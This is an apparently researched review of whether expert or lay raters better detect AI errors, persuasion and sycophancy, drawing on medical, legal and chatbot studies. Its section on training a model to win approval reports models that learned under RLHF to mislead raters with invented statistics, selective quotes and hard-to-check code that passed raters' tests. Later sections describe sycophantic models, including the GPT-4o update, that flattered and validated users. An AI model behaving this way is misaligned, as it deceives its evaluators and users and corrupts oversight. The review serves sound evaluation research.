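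Experts can miss errors they have the knowledge to recognise if they don't think to check for them. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, ten scientists each wrote questions about three of their own papers and assessed an AI system's answers. All ten noticed that the system had misinterpreted their work, but only one noticed at first that it had invented details in references to that work. Most of the others found some invented details only after the researchers gave them a checklist that asked about citations.

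Experts can also be too sure of themselves. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, but less likely to be misled by wrong advice. Professional forecasters also gave less weight to algorithms than laypeople did, and their accuracy suffered. According to the paper, the main cause is how competent people feel. This is a particular concern when experts judge answers outside their speciality, since a cardiologist may still feel qualified to assess an answer about skin disease.

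Rejecting right answers lowers a rater's accuracy more as models improve. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly. A rater who accepts every answer is then right 95% of the time, while an expert who catches half of the wrong answers but also rejects 5% of the right ones is right only about 93% of the time. The expert has the lower overall accuracy, even though the expert's false positive rate (the share of wrong answers accepted) is 50% and the other rater's is 100%.

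Experts' advantage probably shrinks outside their speciality, but these studies don't show how quickly. None of them had the same experts judge answers both inside and outside their speciality under the same protocol.

### Could time, rubrics or search tools close the gap?

If experts do better because they can check more claims, helping lay raters check more claims might be cheaper than hiring experts. In the model above, a good reference source would raise *k* for the same raters.

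Lay marking seems to work best when someone has already written down the right answer. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers, who had no specialised legal expertise, marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with the official answers and relevant legal documents in front of them. Their verdicts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, but no lawyers marked the same answers, so the two could have made some of the same mistakes. As with a rubric, someone with legal knowledge still has to write the official answer first.

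Agarwal and colleagues tried something similar with an AI judge, giving GPT-4 the experts' reasons for their verdicts along with each medical answer. GPT-4's macro-F1 scores rose by five to seven percentage points, but it still did worse than the experts on two of the three sets of questions. The experiment didn't include lay raters, who might make better use of the same reasons.

Search tools are less reliable because a rater has to know what to search for. A rater who looked up the wrong answer about lung reduction surgery would find many genuine medical pages explaining that the surgery can treat emphysema. Unless they realised that these pages were about a different condition, the search could make them more confident in the mistake.

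In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants read long answers by GPT-4, which they knew were usually but not always right, and then researched the claims online. Their confidence in the answers rose even when the answers were wrong. Some participants also received research guidance from GPT-4, but it gave them no overall advantage. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested different kinds of supporting information on members of the public. It suggests that professionals may be less inclined to accept AI explanations, but it did not test any professionals.

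In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 online participants questions that were difficult without specialist knowledge. GPT-4 answered 75% of them correctly. Some participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. This made them more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, but not overall. The researchers also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. They concluded that the people had probably helped by knowing some answers the model did not. If so, the benefit will shrink as models learn more, but it will last longer with specialist raters than with a general crowd.

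Rubrics and checklists can also help experts, as the invented citations showed, so giving them to everyone might improve both groups without closing the gap. There is even less direct evidence for the effect of extra time. Wu and Aji's experts took longer than the crowdworkers, but nobody in that experiment varied the time to see whether it explained the difference.

Laypeople improved most clearly when they received feedback. When Jones and colleagues told participants after each conversation whether their answer was correct, the consistently wrong model persuaded them only 21% of the time, compared with 67% for the consistently right one. An evaluator could do something similar by including answers with known errors and telling raters which errors they missed. However, this teaches raters how much to trust a particular model, not how to find errors in its answers. It also requires an answer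 key, which an expert usually has to write for difficult questions.

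## When do misleading answers persuade experts too?

In several of the experiments above, researchers planted factual errors in answers that offered little evidence for them. Raters also face wrong answers backed by detailed arguments, statistics or citations. These can mislead experts too, sometimes even when they started with the right answer.

### Training a model to win approval

In a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, RLHF made wrong answers more convincing. The experiment used two models with about seven billion parameters each, which is very small by today's standards. One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choices, and the other wrote computer programs.

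The researchers tried to reward the models for whatever people would approve. For one version of the reading model, they used a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), and for another, one built from people's judgements of similar arguments. A pilot study showed that raters checked programs with only two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

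Thirty-five freelancers from the hiring platform Upwork judged the reading questions. Wen and colleagues had used a trial to select them from 45 freelancers, and to select the ten students who judged the programs from 20. Raters were dropped for reasons such as blindly agreeing with the model or submitting verdicts that looked like ChatGPT's.

The table shows how often these raters accepted wrong answers.

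| Task and reward | False positive rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the raters judged wrong answers to the same questions. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, since the freelancers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

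Besides inventing statistics, the trained reading model picked out real fragments of a passage that seemed to favour a wrong answer. It also argued more consistently than the untrained version, which sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Raters easily noticed these reversals. The trained version's mistakes were more often subtle errors about cause and effect.

The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so the students relied on their own tests instead of following the logic. One of its programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, yet its simpler structure made the error easy to find.

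Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the models only for being correct. On a sample of 160 questions, accuracy rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the other rewards. The reading model's explanations were often so unconvincing that raters chose "unsure". This suggests that the reward for approval, rather than reinforcement learning in general, had made the wrong answers persuasive.

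Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed Wen and colleagues' code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found major bugs that made the setup unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. Wen and colleagues' list of training inputs for the reading task includes the question and the answer options but doesn't mention the passage. If the reward model wasn't given the passage, it couldn't check answers against it and could learn only which arguments sounded good.

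In a LessWrong post of the same title, the critics add that they don't dispute the general idea that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. Their objection is about how the models became persuasive. However the trained model learned to defend its wrong answers, the freelancers accepted most of them.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, provide some separate evidence about training. They followed an eight-billion-parameter model through its training and had AI raters judge its answers to school mathematics problems. When raters had accepted a wrong answer without seeing the model's reasoning, seeing the reasoning led them to reject the answer 72% of the time before preference training, but 60% of the time afterwards. The wrong answers may have differed between the two stages, so some of the model's later mistakes may have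 been subtler.

Zhu and colleagues also tested 19 undergraduates on competition-style problems. The students judged 84% of answers correctly without the model's reasoning and 81% with it, so the explanations did not help them overall. Neither this study nor the one by Wen and colleagues compared raters with different levels of expertise.

### Citations that talk physicians out of right answers

Dermatologists were much harder to mislead when they saw no supporting evidence for a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. All but three had finished specialist training, and 20 had at least ten years' experience since then.

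Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in total. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that searches clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook and cites the passages it uses. The physicians marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. They were told to judge the support separately from whether they thought the answer was right.

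With CORA's advice, the physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 did worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. But these totals combine following good advice with resisting bad advice. The next table separates the two for cases in which the physician and CORA initially disagreed and one of them was right.

| Situation | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one citation seemed to |
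|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician switched to CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: physician kept their answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

When a citation seemed to support the wrong answer, physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. These 15 cases account for about two thirds of all the right answers physicians gave up during the study.

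Trusting the citations was usually sensible. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians who rated the citations thought they supported its answer, compared with 65.8% of the others. A physician who gets 71% of questions right alone will generally do better by switching to a supported answer. But trusting citations can also lead physicians to accept a wrong answer when a cited passage matches the topic but doesn't prove the claim.

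A sound passage can still mislead, as the genuine pages about emphysema could mislead someone checking the answer about lung reduction surgery. CORA's physicians couldn't have deferred to a prestigious source by name, because the researchers had hidden the titles of the guidelines and the textbook.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Only 48 decisions tested whether physicians would resist wrong advice, and the 95% interval for the 34.8% figure runs from 17% to 53%. The researchers also didn't randomly assign good and bad citations. A physician who had only guessed the right answer may have been more willing both to see support for CORA's answer and to switch to it. That doubt would then explain some of the difference between the two columns. A better test would show physicians the same wrong answer but give only some of them a citation that appears to support it.

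### Automation bias without persuasive citations

Experts can also follow wrong advice that comes without any citation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. A person with this bias may miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, or accept a false claim because the system made it.

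*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

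Other physicians scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group with some flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, with an interval from about 8 to 20. The first group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

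These averages also include the three cases with sound advice. If receiving errors in the other cases did not affect results on these three, the 14-point fall in correct first diagnoses would correspond to about 29 points on the three cases with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial randomly assigned who received the errors, so it provides stronger evidence of cause and effect than the CORA study. But every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training reduced the harm.

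People can also move part of the way towards bad advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in tissue images were tumour cells. They judged 20 images alone and judged the same images again two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. A simple way to describe the result is:

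final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI estimate

Here *w* is the weight that the person gives the AI's estimate. Suppose 30% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, a pathologist first estimates 32%, and the AI suggests 12%. If *w* is 0.5, the final estimate is 22%. One common form of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the pathologist would wrongly conclude that the sample is unsuitable. In the experiment, participants gave the AI's estimate a weight of about 0.44 and their own about 0.55.

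The AI made the estimates more accurate on average. But in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), a participant's estimate moved from the right side of the 25% threshold to the wrong side after they saw a wrong AI estimate. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of these changes could be ordinary variation between two estimates of the same image.

This 7% can't be compared directly with the 65% of cases in which CORA's physicians abandoned a right answer after seeing apparent support for a wrong one, because Rosbach and colleagues divided by all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the participant was already wrong. By the same method, CORA's physicians gave up a right answer after wrong advice in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2%.

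Counting only reversals also misses errors that an AI reinforces. *What's the Difference?* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which AI advice sometimes matched a pathologist's own flawed estimate and strengthened the mistake, an effect the experimenters called "false confirmation". A rater who makes the same mistake as a model can therefore become more confident in a wrong verdict without changing it.

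### Specialists and non-specialists given the same wrong advice

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) offers the clearest comparison of physicians with different expertise. The study showed the same eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each case came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts had written all the advice, but some participants were told that it came from an AI system.

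| Response to the two cases with wrong advice | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis both times | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Rejected the wrong advice both times | 28.3% | 17.3% |

If everyone else got one of the two cases right, radiologists misdiagnosed about 50% of the cases with wrong advice, and the other physicians misdiagnosed about 62%.

The radiologists' advantage may have come mostly from reading X-rays better, rather than from resisting advice. Their diagnostic performance was 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians' was 38% better, so the content of the advice affected both groups. Some participants would presumably have missed the same diagnoses unaided, but the experiment had no condition without advice to measure this.

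The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on mammograms in which seniority made more difference. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
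|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups performed almost equally well, so an evaluator who tested raters mainly on correct answers could easily conclude that experience adds nothing. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers did far better than the others but still got more than half of the cases wrong. Deliberately building trust at the start may have made the suggestions harder to resist than they would be in practice.

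Two further studies point in the same direction. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback on medical images lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points across all participants and by 9.6 points among students. Rosbach and colleagues found that people with more years in pathology relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four experience bands. Only two participants were in the lowest band, so the comparison provides little evidence about beginners.

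Even the less expert groups in these studies had medical training. Laypeople might do much worse, but they might also distrust medical AI more, and none of these experiments tested either possibility. The studies of dermatologists, AI-trained physicians and pathologists had no lay group, so they show that experts can be misled but not whether they are misled as often as laypeople.

*Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (Du, Paluch and colleagues, 2024) offers one small comparison, in which a real patient used GPT-4 for self-diagnosis while a doctor assessed its replies. The patient struggled to identify errors that the doctor could recognise. This is consistent with expertise helping, but a study of one patient and one doctor can't show how much it helps.

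### Why knowledge can fail

One reason is that checking an answer takes time and effort. The doctor in the study by Du and colleagues said that checking GPT-4's replies took more effort than making a diagnosis without it. Chanda and colleagues expected their 16 questions to take 20 to 30 minutes, which leaves less than two minutes to answer each question, read CORA's citations and reconsider. With so little time, even specialists may check only that a passage is relevant.

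Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure by giving participants only ten seconds for half of the images. Wrong AI estimates overturned correct assessments 19 times with the limit and 19 times without it. But the resulting errors were larger under time pressure, with final estimates off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 points without the limit. Participants also relied more on the AI when they had less time.

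But more time doesn't always solve the problem. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had more than 12 minutes per case and could use other resources, yet the planted errors misled them. In the earlier pathology experiment, time pressure even weakened false confirmation. A person with more time may spend it looking for reasons to agree with an answer they already believe.

Experts also learn to trust certain kinds of evidence, such as guideline extracts, marked-up scans and orderly clinical reasoning. An AI can produce all of these in support of a wrong answer. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even with visual explanations that might have exposed the bias. In another study it describes, written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although a substantial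 number of the explanations contained errors.

Non-specialists may depend on explanations more than specialists do. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians correct advice, sometimes with a mark on the X-ray showing where to look. The marks improved the performance of internal and emergency physicians by 5.7%. Radiologists improved by 3.4%, which could have been due to chance. Misleading marks might therefore harm non-specialists more, but this experiment tested only correct advice.

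Third, experts can be misled at the edge of their speciality. CORA's question sets covered 591 skin conditions, and few dermatologists can know them all equally well. For a rare disease, a specialist may have little more than a general sense of what sounds plausible. In the 2021 X-ray study, wrong advice did particular damage in two cases with abnormalities in places that readers often overlook, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify.

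The simple model from the previous section assumed that raters always reject a wrong answer once they recognise the error. CORA's physicians show why this is too optimistic, since some of them abandoned answers that were right. Let *d* be the share of recognised errors that a rater accepts anyway after seeing persuasive support. As before, *k* is the share of errors that the rater recognises, and *a* is the share of the remaining wrong answers that they accept. Then:

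false positive rate = k × d + (1 − k) × a

When *d* is zero, the chest physician and the lay rater from the earlier example still have rates of 24% and 64%. If persuasive citations lead both raters to dismiss half of the errors they recognise, the physician's rate rises to 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 59%, and the lay rater's rises to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 74%. The gap falls from 40 percentage points to 15 because the physician recognises more errors and therefore dismisses more of them.

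This calculation assumes that experts and laypeople are equally easy to talk out of a correct judgement. Experts may be harder to persuade, in which case the gap would shrink less. None of these studies measured *d* for experts and laypeople on the same answers.

### Accepting advice and rating an answer

In most of these experiments, people made a diagnosis or an estimate after seeing advice, whereas raters in an AI evaluation usually score the answer itself. People can give an answer a low rating and still follow it, so the two measures can lead to different conclusions.

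In the 2021 X-ray study, radiologists rated inaccurate advice about one point lower than accurate advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. The radiologists' ratings distinguished good advice from bad much better, but bad advice still had a large effect on their diagnoses. Radiologists also rated advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI instead of a human, but they were no less likely to follow it.

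*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found a similar mismatch. Participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations on average but accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists who classified skin images and relied little on AI overall. The two studies differed in task as well as profession, so specialist knowledge may not explain the contrast.

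People may also say they trust an answer without acting on it. Chanda and colleagues refer to an experiment in which citations increased non-experts' stated trust in AI answers, even when the researchers had chosen the citations at random. The experiment doesn't show whether those people would have acted on the answers. We would therefore learn little about which group is more susceptible by comparing laypeople's trust ratings with physicians' final decisions.

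Whether experts see the AI's answer before forming their own may also matter. CORA's physicians had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, so they had a position to defend. Raters in an evaluation often see the model's answer first. Gaube and colleagues suggest that early advice may lead physicians to look for features that confirm it instead of examining the case thoroughly. If so, an expert who would have found the right answer alone may miss it after seeing a misleading one.

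AI suggestions can also influence raters' labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowdworkers to label the themes in conversations about subjects such as vaccination. Some workers saw labels suggested by a language model. They adopted many of the suggestions and felt more confident than the other workers, but worked no faster. Language models scored significantly higher when the researchers evaluated them against the labels from workers who had seen suggestions. The themes were partly a matter of interpretation, so these workers weren't necessarily wrong to agree with the suggestions, but the higher scores partly reflected the suggestions' influence on the labels used as the standard.

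## Do experts resist flattery and agreement better than lay raters?

CORA's dermatologists gave up correct answers because an AI system disagreed with them. Sycophantic models create the opposite problem by agreeing with people who are wrong.

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "My sister missed my birthday. She obviously doesn't care about me." The chatbot replies that the sister clearly doesn't respect them. A rater may not notice that the reply presents a guess about the sister's motives as a fact, or may notice but still like the reply and score it highly. The person who wrote the message may become more certain that their sister doesn't care, even if they would have spotted the same flaw in a stranger's conversation.

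Noticing flattery, disliking it and resisting it are different things. A therapist could easily notice flattery in transcripts but fail to resist it during a family argument of their own. Researchers have compared lay and expert raters mainly on noticing. No published experiment seems to have exposed both groups to the same flattery and measured which group resisted it better.

### Noticing endorsement in a stranger's conversation

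The lay raters in the study by Chi and colleagues missed 12 of the 30 endorsements that two clinically trained raters both marked. The raters were marking replies from GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, which answered 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once without special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist.

Both roles made the replies more soothing. The friend role also made them endorse the writer's view of events more often and offer fewer alternative interpretations, while the therapist role had the opposite effects. According to the AI judges that scored the full set, the friend's replies were 13 percentage points more likely than the therapist's to state guesses about other people's motives or the future as facts.

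The human ratings covered a much smaller sample of 90 replies to 30 posts. Each of 94 US adults read one post with its three replies and noted which of nine behaviours each reply contained. They didn't know that an AI had written the replies. The trained raters judged 60 of the same replies. The table compares the lay raters' majority vote with the trained raters' judgment in cases where both trained raters agreed.

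| Type of behaviour | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing the writer | 86% | 59% | 72.5% |
| Offering another perspective | 67% | 80% | 73.5% |
| Endorsing the writer's view | 60% | 86% | 73% |

The averages are almost identical, so by this measure the lay raters could tell whether a reply endorsed someone's view about as well as they could tell whether it was soothing. They were just readier to call a reply soothing. An evaluator could probably catch more endorsement by flagging a reply whenever one lay rater marks it, instead of requiring a majority, though this would also produce more false alarms.

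Individual lay raters were much less reliable than the majority vote suggests. Chi and colleagues measured their consistency with an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. It was 0.29 for soothing and only 0.08 for endorsement, and the interval for endorsement included zero. With about three raters per reply, a different set of raters could easily have reached a different majority verdict on endorsement.

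The experts' standard is uncertain too. On endorsement, the average lay score agreed with the average trained score about as well (weighted kappa 0.41) as the two trained raters agreed with each other (0.40). Averaging removes some of the noise from individual ratings, so this doesn't show that a typical lay rater is as good as a trained one. But it makes it hard to conclude that laypeople can't recognize endorsement at all.

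The researchers also deliberately included many replies with high endorsement scores. These replies are useful for testing raters, but they may be easier to recognise than the milder endorsement in ordinary conversations. If so, lay raters would miss more than 40% of the endorsement in those conversations.

Lay raters identified the role behind a reply 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, but they rated the roles' replies as similarly helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, the friend averaged 2.87, the therapist 2.78 and the default version 2.73. Desirability scores were similarly close. An evaluation based on helpfulness scores would therefore have missed the extra endorsement.

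Asking experts whether a reply was helpful might have missed the behaviour as well. Chi and colleagues report no helpfulness scores from the trained raters, who may also have liked the friend's replies. The comparison shows that asking about a particular behaviour reveals more than asking whether a reply is helpful, and this could be true of both groups.

### Lay raters are more generous about empathy

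Laypeople may overlook flattery partly because they interpret supportive-sounding replies charitably. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* compared crowdworkers with three communication specialists on 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the specialists on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. Their agreement with the specialists was fairly low, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.58 among the specialists.

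In one conversation, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The specialists considered this dismissive because it treated the other person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One crowdworker agreed, but three others marked it as validating the person's emotions, encouraging them to say more, or showing understanding. In one dataset, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the conversations that the specialists found dismissive. The specialists never contradicted each other in this way.

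The researchers suggest that crowdworkers may have judged the supporter's apparent intentions, while specialists judged the words. A rater who focuses on how well-meaning a chatbot seems could easily overlook what it endorses, but the study measured empathy, not sycophancy.

For one dataset, the people who had sought support also rated how the replies made them feel. The crowdworkers' ratings were closer to theirs than the specialists' were on six of nine aspects, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Both the crowdworkers and the support-seekers may have scored generously out of politeness, which would inflate their agreement. Lay raters may still be the better choice for predicting whether a reply will comfort someone, but their generosity is a problem when the aim is to find out whether the reply also encourages a false belief.

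Experts agree with each other much more when sycophancy involves a concrete action. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians read 95 simulated emergency-care conversations and judged whether the model had given in to the patient. One said yes in 45.3% of cases and the other in 44.2%, and their kappa was 0.94. Raters can more easily see whether a model gave a patient what they asked for than whether a sympathetic sentence treats a guess as a fact. Laypeople did not judge these conversations, but they might also have done well on such a clear question.

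### People like agreement, up to a point

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants consistently rated sycophantic replies about personal conflicts higher in quality. They trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again, although the conversations left them more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

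People also choose sycophantic models when they can compare them with alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people hold short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots. All three had the same instructions on tone and style, but one affirmed people's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33.3% expected from an even split.

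People who chose the agreeable chatbot tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. In another experiment by the same researchers, participants rated a sycophantic chatbot well above a neutral one for emotional support and for making them feel valued, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. Many people therefore seem to enjoy agreement without mistaking it for better information. A single overall preference score would not show this difference.

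The preference lasted through three weeks of conversations held every other day. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it and consistently found it more helpful than people with the neutral chatbot found theirs. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared how well four versions of GPT-5.4-mini kept to the truth with how much people liked them. One version had no special instructions, two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the objective version still ended up right on 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for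 the strongly sycophantic one.

Separately, 200 people each discussed a topic, such as the four-day working week, with one of the four versions. They rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. The objective version also scored lowest on satisfaction. The accuracy test used different questions, so these participants weren't knowingly choosing wrong answers. They may also have disliked the objective version's manner more than its disagreement, since the instructions changed both.

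The two sycophantic versions were no more popular than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users a lot. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found something similar when 1,500 people consulted chatbots about economic decisions. On a five-point scale, participants rated a more sycophantic chatbot only 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than one about as sycophantic as typical commercial models.

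These results are compatible if people dislike being challenged but don't want endless praise. Asking raters which answer they prefer may then reward a model for becoming fairly agreeable, but not excessively so. However, the participants came from the general public, so these studies don't show whether professionals have different preferences. A doctor who can recognise sycophancy may still dislike being challenged by a chatbot.

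### What the GPT-4o episode shows about experts

OpenAI once had to choose between users who liked a sycophantic model and experts who had reservations about it. The model was an update to GPT-4o, which ChatGPT used at the time, and OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

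OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in A/B tests seemed to like the model.

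OpenAI also had experts talk to the model, in what it calls "vibe checks", and some of them said that its behaviour felt slightly off. According to the company, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation that could have settled the matter, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable numbers. It relied on the numbers and later called this the wrong decision.

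*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation republished by Khaleej Times, suggests that the warning was more specific. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that the new version felt off, was too eager to prolong conversations, and validated users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The two accounts may be compatible if the team discussed the problem informally but never recorded it as a formal test result. Either way, some experts had noticed a problem that the A/B tests hadn't shown.

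The testers' expertise probably helped. They were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. Their expertise is different from the subject knowledge of a doctor or lawyer.

The testers also had a different task from the users. OpenAI asked them whether the model felt helpful, respectful and in line with its values, and gave them plenty of time to decide. The A/B tests recorded users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of replies, and how much they used the model. A user who found the answer useful but the praise excessive might well have pressed thumbs-up, and OpenAI would not have learned of that objection.

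Lay users do seem to have noticed the problem after the full release. Within two days, OpenAI could tell from early usage and other signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. This may be because the much larger group included more people who objected, or because people could now complain in their own words. Both the raters and the questions differed, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the testers' advantage came from expertise.

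It does show that experts' doubts are of little use if an evaluation doesn't take them into account. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and will block a launch over behavioural concerns even when A/B tests look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the withdrawal, the company also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might still reward some sycophancy, because people in the three-week experiment consistently enjoyed it.

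### When the model agrees with an expert

*AI as Equalizer or Amplifier* (2025) proposes that experts can detect and correct a sycophantic model, while novices reinforce their own errors by giving it uninformed feedback. This is plausible because a physician who knows the right answer won't be misled when a model praises a wrong one. But sycophancy is most dangerous when people are already mistaken, and an expert who is mistaken lacks the knowledge needed to recognize the flattery.

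The closest experiments on professionals used AI advice that happened to agree with them. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, measured false confirmation, in which an AI reinforces a pathologist's mistake. The 28 participants followed the AI more closely when its estimate resembled their own mistaken one, and agreement tended to make them more confident. The design closely matches that of *Stuck on Suggestions*, so the two papers may describe the same experiment and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

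Their paper also summarises a study in which medical professionals used AI to assess the risk of recurring ear infections. When the AI confirmed a physician's wrong diagnosis, almost none of the physicians changed it. These confirmed mistakes made up two thirds of all errors in the study. Some of them would have happened without the AI, since people rarely revise a diagnosis when nothing contradicts it, but the AI's agreement removed an opportunity to catch them.

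Other professions show the same pattern. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that mental health professionals and psychology students were more inclined to trust and accept an AI's recommendation when it matched their own diagnosis. *Just like I thought* found that police officers also trusted recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement, and that explaining the recommendations didn't increase their trust.

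Participants who claimed more expertise in Bashkirova and Krpan's study were more sceptical when the AI disagreed with them. This scepticism might protect them from bad advice, but not from flattery, and someone who dismisses disagreement and accepts agreement would be especially susceptible to a sycophantic model. The study doesn't show how experts compare with lay raters, because it had no lay group and even its students had a strong understanding of diagnosis.

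Trusting agreement is sensible when a second opinion is independent. Let *p* be the chance that an expert is right alone, *a* the chance that the AI agrees when the expert is right, and *b* the chance that it agrees when the expert is wrong. Then:

chance that the expert is right, given agreement = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

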